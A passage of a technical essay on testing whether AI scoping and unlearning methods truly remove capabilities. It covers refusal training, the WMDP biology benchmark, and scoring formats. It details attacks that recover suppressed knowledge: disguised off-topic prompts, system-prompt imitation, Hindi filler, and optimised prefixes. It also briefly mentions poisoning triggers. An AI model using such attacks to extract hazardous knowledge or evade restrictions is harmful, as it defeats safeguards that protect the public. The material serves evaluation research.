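| Circuit breakers | 10 / 100 / 79 | 16 / 100 / 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 / 100 / 54 | 26 / 100 / 64 |
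| Probe | 19 / 100 / 91 | 4 / 100 / 93 |

Every method that involved training looked nearly perfect on listed topics. On unlisted topics, with the language tasks permitted, fine-tuning to refuse caught only 28% of requests, compared with 79% for circuit breakers and 91% for the probe. An evaluator who split the data by question instead of by topic would have seen rates of 95%, 100% and 100% for the same three methods, and might well have chosen fine-tuning because it hardly ever rejected a permitted request. Fine-tuning also scored higher on the permitted tasks, averaging 0.46 against 0.25 for circuit breakers.

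Fine-tuning even did worse on unlisted topics than the system prompt alone, 28% against 42%, although the fine-tuned model was given the same prompt. One plausible explanation is that training taught the model to answer six varied kinds of request and refuse two narrow kinds, so an unfamiliar request looked more like the ones it had learned to answer. In the other setting, with six categories to reject, fine-tuning did better than the prompt alone, 52% against 28%.

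Yunis and colleagues describe question answering, GSM8k and Alpaca as categories used only for testing, but the task lists in the longer version of the paper place GSM8k in the training data for this second experiment. That leaves only question answering and Alpaca as categories not listed for training. If the correlation between requests within each category were 0.1, as in the invented example, the 512 test requests would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin around 28% would be about 20 points. The gap between fine-tuning and circuit breakers is still large enough to take seriously, especially since both methods were tested on the same requests, but the gap between circuit breakers and the probe is much less certain.

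### More variety, and closer neighbours

If a model learns too narrow a rule for what to reject, the obvious remedy is to train it on a wider range of rejected examples. Yunis and colleagues tested this by adding categories while keeping the total at 2,048 examples, so any improvement had to come from variety rather than more data. Circuit breakers did relatively better than fine-tuning with few categories, but fine-tuning became much stronger with more. On summarisation and program execution, circuit breakers got worse as variety increased, while DPO improved.

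The amount of data mattered less. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, though results varied a lot between tasks. A developer would therefore probably do better to collect ten requests from each of a hundred topics than a thousand requests about programming.

Another experiment drew the boundary within a category. The model had to accept one task, such as summarising news, and reject other kinds of summarising. Most of the trained methods worked when the rejected examples included those other kinds. Without them, circuit breakers and the probe still did well, but fine-tuning and DPO struggled on summarisation. This is the closest the paper comes to testing missing sub-topics, although it concerns refusals rather than lost knowledge.

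In the reverse arrangement, where the only rejected examples were other summarising tasks, circuit breakers did very poorly on requests unrelated to summarising, while DPO did quite well. But on sentiment analysis with an equally narrow rejection set, circuit breakers were among the best methods. So no method in the paper generalises reliably in every direction, and a good result on distant topics can't replace a test on close ones.

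### When users disguise the request

All of those results come from plain requests. In an appendix, Yunis and colleagues gave an attacker control of the user's message but not of the system prompt, and tried seven ways to get an off-topic answer. The simpler ones imitated a system prompt inside the message, showed the model an example of an off-topic answer, or began with a permitted exchange before changing the subject. The slowest used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, so the team tried it on only 10 requests per category.

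The system prompt and fine-tuning to refuse both worked poorly on unseen topics. Circuit breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, worked better, as did the probe, though it also tended to reject permitted requests. Yunis and colleagues concluded that no method was close to perfect, whereas circuit breakers had given better results on harmful requests. They suggest that the distinction between on-topic and off-topic requests may be less simple than the one between safe and unsafe requests.

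When requests were written in base-64, an encoding that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, the model neither refused nor answered. Its replies were mostly stock phrases in the same encoding, or invalid code. An evaluator who counts every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would conclude that this attack defeated every method, although the model had shown no off-topic capability.

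### Agents with a purpose and a prompt

Many companies scope a model with only a system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this case. It includes prompts for 21 agents, such as a banking helper and an assistant that books medical appointments. Each prompt specifies what the agent should do, what it must refuse and how to resist manipulation.

Every agent received the same 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, after a language model had rewritten each one to look like part of that agent's business while keeping its content. For example, a fraction to simplify might become a figure in a compliance audit. A second model judged that about 99% of the rewritten questions kept the original content. Each agent also received 50 permitted questions per language, and three people had to agree that each question was in scope.

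These are some of the results in English, as percentages:

| Model | Accepts permitted | Refuses plain off-topic | Refuses disguised off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |

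These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products. In the last two columns, Qwen-3 refused nearly every plain question but fewer than a third of the disguised ones, although the topics were identical. It must have relied heavily on how a question looked.

The design of the plain test may have encouraged this. Its off-topic questions were multiple-choice exam questions, while the permitted ones were questions a customer might ask. A model could get a high score by refusing anything that resembled an exam. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing the permitted and off-topic questions in the same style, so that they differ only in topic.

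Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of the plain questions in English but only 50% in Chinese, so testing a held-out topic in one language is only a partial test.

Lei and colleagues combine the results into a score for what they call operational safety. With $A$ for the acceptance rate on permitted questions and $R$ for the average of the two refusal rates,

$$OS = \frac{2AR}{A + R} .$$

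This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Llama-3.3 has $A = 99.6$ and $R = 37.0$, which gives 53.9. The combined score doesn't show whether an agent failed on plain or disguised questions, so the separate rates are still necessary.

The benchmark's question count can also make its coverage look broader than it is. Each model faced 211,113 disguised questions across the 21 agents and three languages, but these are all versions of the same 3,351 originals, which come from a much smaller number of academic subjects. The range of subjects limits how far the results generalise to other topics, just as the range of agents does for other jobs.

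### Restricting by what to keep

A method that learns what to reject can always learn the wrong boundary from its examples. Hernandez tried to build the restriction from what is permitted instead. His thesis implements passive scoping after the original training, using filters based on sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. He reports that the filters increased safety relative to LoRA fine-tuning and prompting but left room for improvement.

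In principle, such a filter needs no list of forbidden topics, so it can't overfit to one. The evaluator still has to hide the test topics from whoever tunes the filter, because adjusting it until the model fails at chess has the same effect as putting chess on a list. Testing on held-out permitted topics also becomes more important, because the filter may block legitimate requests if the examples of the permitted job are too narrow.

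Hernandez also worked with Delcourt and colleagues on a smaller comparison using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Science and mathematics subjects from MMLU were in scope, and the other subjects were out of scope. Prompting was unreliable and often damaged performance, while fine-tuning reduced out-of-scope accuracy only modestly. Probes distinguished the two groups more than 90% of the time at the best layers, and using them to block requests greatly reduced out-of-scope answers.

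This agrees with the larger study, but it is weak evidence. The original models scored 33% and 48% on the in-scope subjects and about the same on the rest, where guessing gives 25%. The smaller model's out-of-scope accuracy could therefore fall only about 8 points before reaching chance, so this measure could barely have distinguished a good restriction from a poor one. Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous test would need a much larger design.

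### Perfect refusal without any removal

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, so even 100% refusal on every held-out topic, in every language and under every disguise, would support only the claim that the model refuses, not that it has lost the capability.

For example, the probe had the best rate on unlisted topics when the language tasks were permitted, even though it never changes the language model. Similarly, in the agent benchmark, Lei and colleagues added a short reminder of the system prompt after each question. This raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85% without changing its weights, and the model still accepted 98% of permitted questions.

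*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes models in which an operator can limit how much of the internal computation a request may use. It describes the control as smooth and reversible, and reports that the control can suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. The method might do very well on held-out topics, but it hides the capability by design, because the operator can turn the control back up. Some developers would regard being able to restore the capability as an advantage.

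A "rejection" can be either a refusal or broken output. Yunis and colleagues detected refusals by looking for words like "cannot" or "sorry" in the first 30 characters of a reply. Circuit breakers often make a model repeat itself instead of refusing politely, so the researchers also counted repetitive output as a rejection for that method. This is reasonable when the aim is to stop off-topic answers, and their detector made only one mistake in a check of 90 replies. But the resulting percentage combines both outcomes, and neither establishes what the weights contain.

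To test the stronger claims, the evaluator can keep the same held-out topics but has to count correct answers instead of refusals. This requires questions that a model can't pass by guessing or fail just because of their format. For the zero-information claim, the evaluator also has to split the individual removed facts into separate sets.

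## Writing and scoring questions so that they measure knowledge

Counting correct multiple-choice answers can overstate or understate what a model knows, and an evaluator has to guard against both errors. A model that has lost all its knowledge of cooking may still choose the right answer from four options because it is the longest. Scoping may also damage a model's ability to choose a letter, so that it fails questions whose answers it still knows. Both errors can occur with WMDP, the benchmark used for many of the scores above.

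### How WMDP was built

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. They started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through, and wrote four-option questions about knowledge that would help at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Because a public list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, the questions cover proxies, meaning knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

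Li and colleagues checked the public proxy questions against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This supports using the proxies, although with only 122 questions the margin of error around a chance score is nearly 8 percentage points either way.

"The WMDP Benchmark" infers that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. It draws a weaker conclusion from a high score, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. Low scores need the same caution, because the test format, as well as missing knowledge, can lower a score.

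The number of questions depends on the version. Li and colleagues count 4,157 in one version of their paper, including 1,520 on biology, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. Later work on the biology part uses 1,273 questions. A test report should therefore name the version used.

### Three ways to score an answer

Li and colleagues used letter scoring. The prompt $p$ contains the question, four labelled options and the word "Answer:". The evaluator doesn't wait for a reply, but compares the probabilities that the model $M$ assigns to the four letters as the next token:

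$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p; M) .$$

Text scoring drops the letters. The prompt is the question $q$ alone, and the evaluator measures how probable the model finds the wording of each option $a$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|} \log \Pr(a \mid q; M) ,$$

where $|a|$ is the option's length in tokens. Without this division, long answers would usually lose, because every extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one.

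An example question is "What makes a sponge cake rise if the recipe has no baking powder?" The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each word | Probability of the whole text | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Salt | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.0200 | −3.91 |
| B. Air beaten into the eggs | 0.22 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.0011 | −1.37 |
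| C. Vanilla extract | 0.19 | 0.01, 0.50 | 0.0050 | −2.65 |
| D. Lemon juice | 0.18 | 0.008, 0.60 | 0.0048 | −2.67 |

Letter scoring selects A and marks the model wrong, while text scoring selects B and marks it right. Without the division, text scoring would have selected salt. But the division also has a drawback, because the words "into the" are easy to predict from ordinary English and so raise B's average without any knowledge of cakes.

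In free generation, the model sees only the question and writes an answer, which a person or a program grades. This is closest to how people use a chatbot, and guessing usually scores near zero instead of 25% because a model can rarely succeed by luck. The answers are harder to grade, though. A program that demands the exact words will reject "whisked egg whites", while a lenient one may accept "the way you mix it". Grading the original model's answers the same way and checking some by hand shows how often the grader rejects a correct answer.

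### One model, several verdicts

The choice of format can reverse a conclusion. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attacked an unlearned model with an optimised prefix, a string of tokens that a search algorithm had tuned to bring out the missing answers. With this prefix in place, the model got 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions by letter, close to the original model. By free generation, the same prefix gave only 26.3%. (Whether such a prefix can also add knowledge is a separate question.)

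The paper isn't entirely clear about how it measured the lower figure. The main text describes free generation, but a chart caption refers to text scoring. For text scoring, 26.3% would be about chance. For free generation, it would mean the model could still state the answers to about a quarter of the questions. The gap between the formats is large either way, but only a chance-level score would be compatible with the knowledge being absent.

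Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar pattern. They tended to restore letter accuracy to the original model's level but restored text accuracy much less, particularly after unlearning with NPO. An evaluator who scored only letters would have concluded that the knowledge was back, when the training may instead have restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or taught it tricks for them.

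Feng and colleagues also compared the original Zephyr-7B with an RMU version and an NPO version. For each of 100 biology questions, they searched for a short string that would make the model give the correct answer, and counted a success if the string was shorter than a fixed limit. They did this for three tasks:

| What the model had to do | RMU, compared with the original | NPO, compared with the original |
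|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct letter to the other three | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| Prefer the correct letter to every other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| Write out the correct answer | Fewer | More |

Someone who ran only the second task would report that both methods work well, while someone who ran only the third would report that NPO had made the answers easier to extract.

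They therefore recommend that evaluators publish a "cross-format leakage matrix", a table of how much of the removed information a model still reveals in each format. A practical version would have one column per format and separate rows for the original model, the scoped model and the never-taught reference, before and after each attack. The never-taught rows are important because even a model that never learned the information can score differently in different formats.

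Feng and colleagues argue that a model has not truly unlearned something if it can still produce it in another format. That seems right as long as the evaluator can rule out guessing and information injection. Correct free-response answers are the hardest to attribute to either. High accuracy at choosing the correct letter, with low scores in the other formats, is much weaker evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

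### Questions that don't need the knowledge

Guessing is a serious problem with WMDP. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice what random guessing would give.

All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Independent random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. Memorising the published benchmark probably doesn't fully explain this, because the model that guessed best has a reported knowledge cutoff earlier than the benchmark's release.

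O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. They also built a set for cloze scoring, in which the model completes an answer without seeing the options. As in text scoring, the evaluator runs the model once for each possible answer and compares the average log probabilities. The team excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as "which of the following is the most...", and kept 1,076.

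The effect of these revisions is easy to see in two models that they trained themselves, one on ordinary data and one on data from which they had filtered the relevant biology:

| Questions | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 405 guessable questions | 73% | 57% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43% | 34% |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36% | 27% |

The filtered model got 41% on the full set of 1,273 questions. Much of that score comes from guessable questions, so it could easily be mistaken for a sign of substantial retained knowledge. On the cloze set, the model's score is within the margin of error of chance.

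The robust set is an improvement, but 25% is probably still too low an estimate of what guessing alone can score on it. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models guessed the answer without seeing the question. Their published percentages imply that the best guesser still got 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. The filtered model got about the same score when it did see the questions. The guesser was about ten times larger, so the comparison is rough, but much of the filtered model's apparent knowledge on this set may be guesswork.

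Question format can also affect which method looks best. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers suppressed biology knowledge slightly better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but slightly worse on cloze questions.

They also checked for the opposite error. Filtering might have removed so many exam-style documents that the model no longer understood multiple-choice questions, and its low score would then have little to do with biology. To test this, they trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had also filtered out biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set and the gap of roughly 10 points remained, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

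Anyone writing new questions can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the options similar in length and style and making sure each correct answer still makes sense on its own. It also helps to show the options alone to several models before using a question.

### Telling one failure from another

A wrong answer, a refusal and gibberish all count as zero on an accuracy test, but they are different evidence, because a model that was never taught the material usually still writes fluently. Yoon and colleagues expect a model retrained without some material to invent plausible but incorrect answers about it. An evaluator should therefore sort free replies into correct, partly correct, fluent but wrong, refused and garbled, and compare the proportions with those of a reference model that was never taught the material.

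Garbled output is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Li and colleagues used optimised prompts to attack an unlearned version of Yi-34B, a larger open model. It still produced gibberish after 2,500 search steps, whereas the original model gave the answer in under 50. They regard this as a sign of resilience. The attack did fail, but the result covers only one question from each of two subjects. The gibberish suggests that something disrupted the model's processing, and the knowledge may still be there.

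Letter scoring hides these differences because it always produces a choice. Even if a model would almost certainly refuse, the evaluator can still rank the tiny probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. Adding up the four probabilities exposes this problem. If they total 0.95 in the original model and 0.02 in the scoped one, the scoped model would rarely have answered with a letter. This may partly explain why Feng and colleagues got such different results when the correct letter had to be more probable than every other token.

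A model may also be biased toward one letter. If it always picks A on four-option questions, and the correct answers are spread evenly, it scores 25% regardless of its knowledge. The evaluator can ask each question four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. A model that uses its knowledge will pick the correct answer wherever it appears, while one that always picks A will be right exactly once.

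### What a score at chance means

With about 1,300 four-option questions, the 95% margin of error around chance is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1300}} \approx 0.024 ,$$

or 2.4 points either way. A model that guesses at random should therefore usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because questions on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together.

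A score in this range shows that, in this format, the model chose the correct option about as often as a random guesser would. The model may still know a few of the answers. If it knows a fraction $k$ of them and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + 0.25(1-k)$, which stays below 27.4% until $k$ exceeds about 3%, or around 40 questions. The model may also know a great deal but fail to use that knowledge because it is refusing, garbling its output or favouring one letter.

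A score of 20% is well below the range, so if the correct letters are evenly spread, the model probably retains the knowledge but avoids the correct answers. But avoidance can leave accuracy at exactly 25%, for example if the correct option gets the highest probability on a quarter of the questions and the lowest on nearly all the others. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the correct option gets the lowest probability. TOFU's main measure goes further by comparing the probability of the correct answer with those of incorrect ones, then testing whether the distribution of these ratios matches a retrained model's.

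Chance may not be the right target on the full WMDP biology set, because a model without the knowledge may still score above it. The filtered model scored 41%, though it had never been taught most of the material. Zephyr-7B, which is almost the same size, scored about 31% after RMU, which is closer to chance. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but an ignorant model can apparently gain quite a few points from clues in the options, and the RMU model seems not to have used them. This fits the view that RMU scrambles the model's processing of such questions rather than making it ignorant.

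### Skills that depend on the removed knowledge

Even good factual questions can miss skills that a model learned from the removed material, such as the general mathematical ability in the earlier example of the unauthorised solutions. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a "derived capability" and propose testing it with new tasks that reuse none of the forget set's prompts. For cooking, an evaluator might test factual knowledge by asking what makes a sponge cake rise. To test a derived capability, the evaluator would describe a cake that came out flat, list what the cook did, and ask what to change.

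The scoped model should again match the never-taught reference, so if the reference can repair the cake using general chemistry, the scoped model should too.

Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to poisoned training data, where an attacker plants examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. The test has to measure how often the trigger still works, because asking the model to repeat the planted examples would reveal very little. They cite work in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the trigger's effect.

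Failures on derived tasks are harder to interpret than failures on single facts, because the model may lack the fact or be unable to reason with it. The evaluator can check by asking again with the fact in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it can do the reasoning but couldn't supply the fact. If it still fails, the test doesn't show whether it had the fact.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 new biology questions, asking each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. Their filtered models did well with the passage. After the researchers added circuit breakers, the models did poorly even with the passage. The circuit breakers were therefore blocking the use of biological knowledge even when the prompt supplied it, so a low score from such a model can't show that the knowledge is missing from its weights.

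## Attacking with prompts and by changing activations

A low score on well-made questions doesn't show whether the scoped model lacks the knowledge or just can't use it. Before retraining the model, an evaluator can try to draw out the knowledge by prompting it differently, or by reading and changing its activations as it runs. Neither method changes the weights. If the model then answers correctly, the evaluator has to work out whether the answers came from the weights or from the test itself.

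### Kinds of prompt attack

| Attack | What a success suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question, for instance as a dialogue or in plain terms | The restriction depends on particular words | Whoever reworded the question added a hint |
| Translating it | The restriction covers only some languages | The translation made the right option stand out |
| Putting irrelevant filler in front | The restriction depends on what surrounds the question | The model got better at guessing from the options |
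| Giving worked examples first | The model knew the answer but not the expected form | The examples taught the subject |
| Applying pressure over several turns | The restriction weakens as a conversation goes on | The evaluator's replies gave the answer away |
| Searching for a string automatically | Some input switches the capability back on | The string itself carries answers |

The evaluator should run every attack on the original model too, since it may never have been able to discuss cooking in Turkish.

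Worked examples are safest when they come from a permitted subject, such as food chemistry, because examples about an excluded subject, such as sponge cakes, may teach the model about it. In a conversation, an evaluator who replies "no, try again" after every wrong choice will get the right answer to a four-option question by the fourth attempt, even if the model is only guessing. Evaluators can avoid this by writing the follow-up messages in advance and sending them whether or not the model was right.

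Automated search usually relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. One common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the question. It uses the gradients to find promising replacements for each token, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The final string often looks like nonsense.

### A simple change that defeated one method

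*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested the simpler attacks on eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). The researchers used the WMDP biology questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku prepare the altered versions.

The clearest failure was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and the ELM version about 30%. With a passage of irrelevant Hindi text in front of each question, the ELM version went back up to 57.3%. These are results from a separate set of runs with letter scoring, as percentages:

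| Model and method | Plain | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | As a dialogue | Technical terms removed | In German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ELM | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 30.4 |
| Mistral, ELM | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 30.7 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
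| Llama 3, TAR | 27.8 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

Hindi filler worked against ELM in every family, which would have been hard to predict from the other columns. Translating the questions themselves into Hindi left the Zephyr version at about 29%, so the language alone doesn't explain the effect. Jang and colleagues suggest that how the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but they leave this to future work.

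The filler contains no biology, so it can't have taught the model any. The model might instead have become better at guessing from the options, and a good guesser can score 55% that way. Running the attack on the 868 less guessable questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept would help rule this out. Still, ELM most likely left much of the knowledge in place.

RMU and TAR resisted all of these prompts. Jang and colleagues describe this as robust removal of knowledge, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. TAR also reduced general ability, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of its resistance. They measured general ability with only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

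With RMU, only 37% of the replies to plain questions began with one of the four answer letters, and 39% of those were correct. On the remaining questions, letter scoring gave 25% accuracy, which is exactly chance. RMU may therefore disrupt the model's answers to some questions and barely affect others, or the model may answer mainly when the options offer a clue. Scoring the original model separately on the same two groups of questions would help distinguish these explanations.

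### Why the best attack gives only a lower bound

Write $a(p)$ for a model's accuracy with prompt $p$, $T$ for the prompts that the evaluator tried, and $P$ for all the prompts that a real attacker could try. Since $T$ is part of $P$,

$$\max_{p \in T} a(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} a(p) .$$

A failed attack therefore doesn't show how much of the capability other prompts could bring out. For example, if Jang and colleagues had used only English and Latin filler, ELM would have looked moderately robust.

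RMU is an example of how misleading a failed search can be. When its developers ran GCG against it, the search failed. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains that RMU's target for the activations is the same whatever the words are, so replacing one token with another barely changes what the later layers receive, and the gradients give the search almost no guidance. The paper treats this as robustness, but the search would fail in the same way even if the weights still held all the knowledge.

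*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* adapted the search to RMU. It placed the string before the question, so that the string could take effect before the model detected a hazardous concept. The search also favored strings that kept activations in the layers RMU had altered close to those of the original model. With a prefix of at least 100 tokens, the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. The same approach raised an NPO model's accuracy from 29.5% to 46.0%.

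The inequality concerns true accuracies, but an evaluator only has estimates, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 25%, the chance level, with every prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 1,273 four-option questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the scores varied independently, the best would be about 27.3% on average. The rise from 30.7% to 34.2% with Latin filler on RMU may be partly due to this bias. Choosing the prompt on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half removes the bias.

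### Can a prefix contain the answers?

A long optimised prefix might supply answers instead of uncovering them. Feng and colleagues made this objection to the RMU attack, with a rough estimate. Identifying one of four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions amount to

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a prefix of 100 tokens can carry at most

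$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

There would be just enough room for the answers in the prefix.

The first figure is actually too high, because it charges for answers that a guesser would get right anyway. If the correct letters are evenly spread, the least information that can raise accuracy from 25% to 55% is, per question,

$$\log_2 4 - H(0.55) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

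where $H(0.55)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with a probability of 55%. For 1,300 questions that comes to only about 380 bits. The 1,500 bits are also a theoretical maximum, and a model would have to be extraordinarily good at decoding its own prefix to use them all. But on these numbers, the objection can't be dismissed for lack of room.

The prefix has room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contains them. The attack optimised the prefix on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search would have had to get the answers to the other 1,267 from somewhere, and the only obvious source is the original model, whose activations guided the search. That model can answer many of these questions correctly, but the search compared activations only on the six, so nothing rewarded a prefix for carrying information about the rest.

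More plausibly, the prefix carried something short and general. It may have stopped RMU from scrambling the activations, which would count as uncovering hidden knowledge, or it may have made the model better at guessing. The score of 53.9% is close to what the best guesser achieved without seeing the questions. The weak 26.3% score in the other answer format is also consistent with improved guessing, although it could equally mean that the prefix restored only one way of answering. In the original attack, some prefixes restored fluent conversation but produced answers that were often wrong and overconfident.

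### The overfitted-model experiment

Feng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on the WMDP biology test questions until it overfitted. They then optimised a prefix on this model, using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the same questions for the untouched Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set.

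This shows that a prefix can raise a score by 14 points when there is no unlearning to undo, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that a prefix has reversed unlearning. It is less clear whether the prefix injected knowledge. The untouched model was trained on ordinary data, so it already had some knowledge of biology, and a model with only a billion weights may be poor at applying its knowledge to a multiple-choice test. The prefix could have helped it use that knowledge or exploit clues in the options. If the prefix carried the answers, it should also help a model that was never trained on the subject.

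### The same search on a never-taught model

The best control is therefore to repeat the whole search on a never-taught reference. O'Brien and colleagues have released their ordinary and filtered models, which an evaluator could use like this:

1. Apply the scoping method to the model trained on ordinary data.
2. Search for a prefix on the scoped model, and separately on a filtered model, with the same prefix length, questions, number of steps and number of restarts.
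3. Test each prefix on questions that neither search used, in more than one answer format.
4. Compare the gains.

If the attack raises the scoped model's score from 27% to 54% and the filtered model's from 27% to 31%, most of the scoped model's gain probably comes from hidden knowledge. If the filtered model also reaches 50%, the attack is supplying answers or improving guesses, and the scoped model's gain is little evidence of hidden knowledge.

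The filtered model can be an unfair control if the search uses the original model's activations as a guide. The scoped model started as a copy of the original, while the filtered model learned its internal representations from scratch, so its activations may be much harder to match to the original's. Repeating both searches without the guide would show whether the guide affects the comparison.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a version of the control using soft tokens. An ordinary token corresponds to a fixed list of numbers that the model reads. A soft token is a list that the attacker can set freely, so it need not correspond to any word. For each question about the invented authors in TOFU, Chen and colleagues counted how many soft tokens it took to make the model give the wanted answer. The averages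 for Llama 2 were 3.07 in a model never trained on the invented authors, 2.95 in one trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant.

So the attack worked just as easily on a model with nothing to reveal. Chen and colleagues then used it to make a model output random characters. One soft token was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, which contains about 980 bits, the same amount of information that 65 ordinary tokens could carry. Ten soft tokens produced more than 400 characters.

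This rules out the number of soft tokens as a measure of what a model knows. It doesn't settle the dispute about the RMU attack, because Chen and colleagues optimised a separate input for each answer, which they had to know beforehand. The RMU attack used one string of ordinary tokens and tested it on questions that weren't used to find it. Chen and colleagues think ordinary tokens may suit this kind of audit better because such tokens are weaker, but they regard the question as open.

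### Setting an injection budget

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. Counting bits is only a heuristic, but it distinguishes the attacks quite well. Picking the best of 20 prepared prompts adds at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4$ bits, as long as nobody used the answers to write the prompts. That is far too few to convey hundreds of answers, so the Hindi-filler result is more convincing than its score alone suggests. A 100-token search can add up to 1,500 bits, so it needs the never-taught control much more.

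A report should also state the number of questions whose answers the search could use and name any other model that guided it. Answers can enter the prefix from either source, and the prefix's length doesn't reflect this.

The same reasoning supports a stricter test for memorised passages. For a text $y$, let $x^*$ be the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. The adversarial compression ratio is

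$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

with lengths in tokens. A ratio of 10 means that a 5-token prompt produced a 50-token passage, which the prompt was too short to spell out. Feng and colleagues treat success on such a test as strong evidence that the information is present, and failure as inconclusive. Predictable prose is easy to compress even for a model that has never seen it, so the never-taught model should take this test too. One-word answers leave too little room for the ratio to be useful.

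### Reading the activations

An evaluator can also look for the answer inside the model, without changing the input. For example, they can train a linear probe to predict the correct option from the activations at one layer, then test it on other questions. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that points to the answer, even if the model doesn't state it. But the probe may have learned to spot long options, so it needs the same comparison with a never-taught model.

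The logit lens needs no training. At the end of its computation, a model converts its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that conversion early, to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) ,$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling. The evaluator can then see which letter the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. In the original Zephyr-7B, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* could read correct answers this way from layer 19, and the best layer gave 66.2%. After NPO the best layer gave 38.6%, and after RMU only 31.8%.

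The next experiment shows why those RMU figures aren't good evidence of removal, even though Jang and colleagues also found no meaningful information with probes.

### Changing the activations

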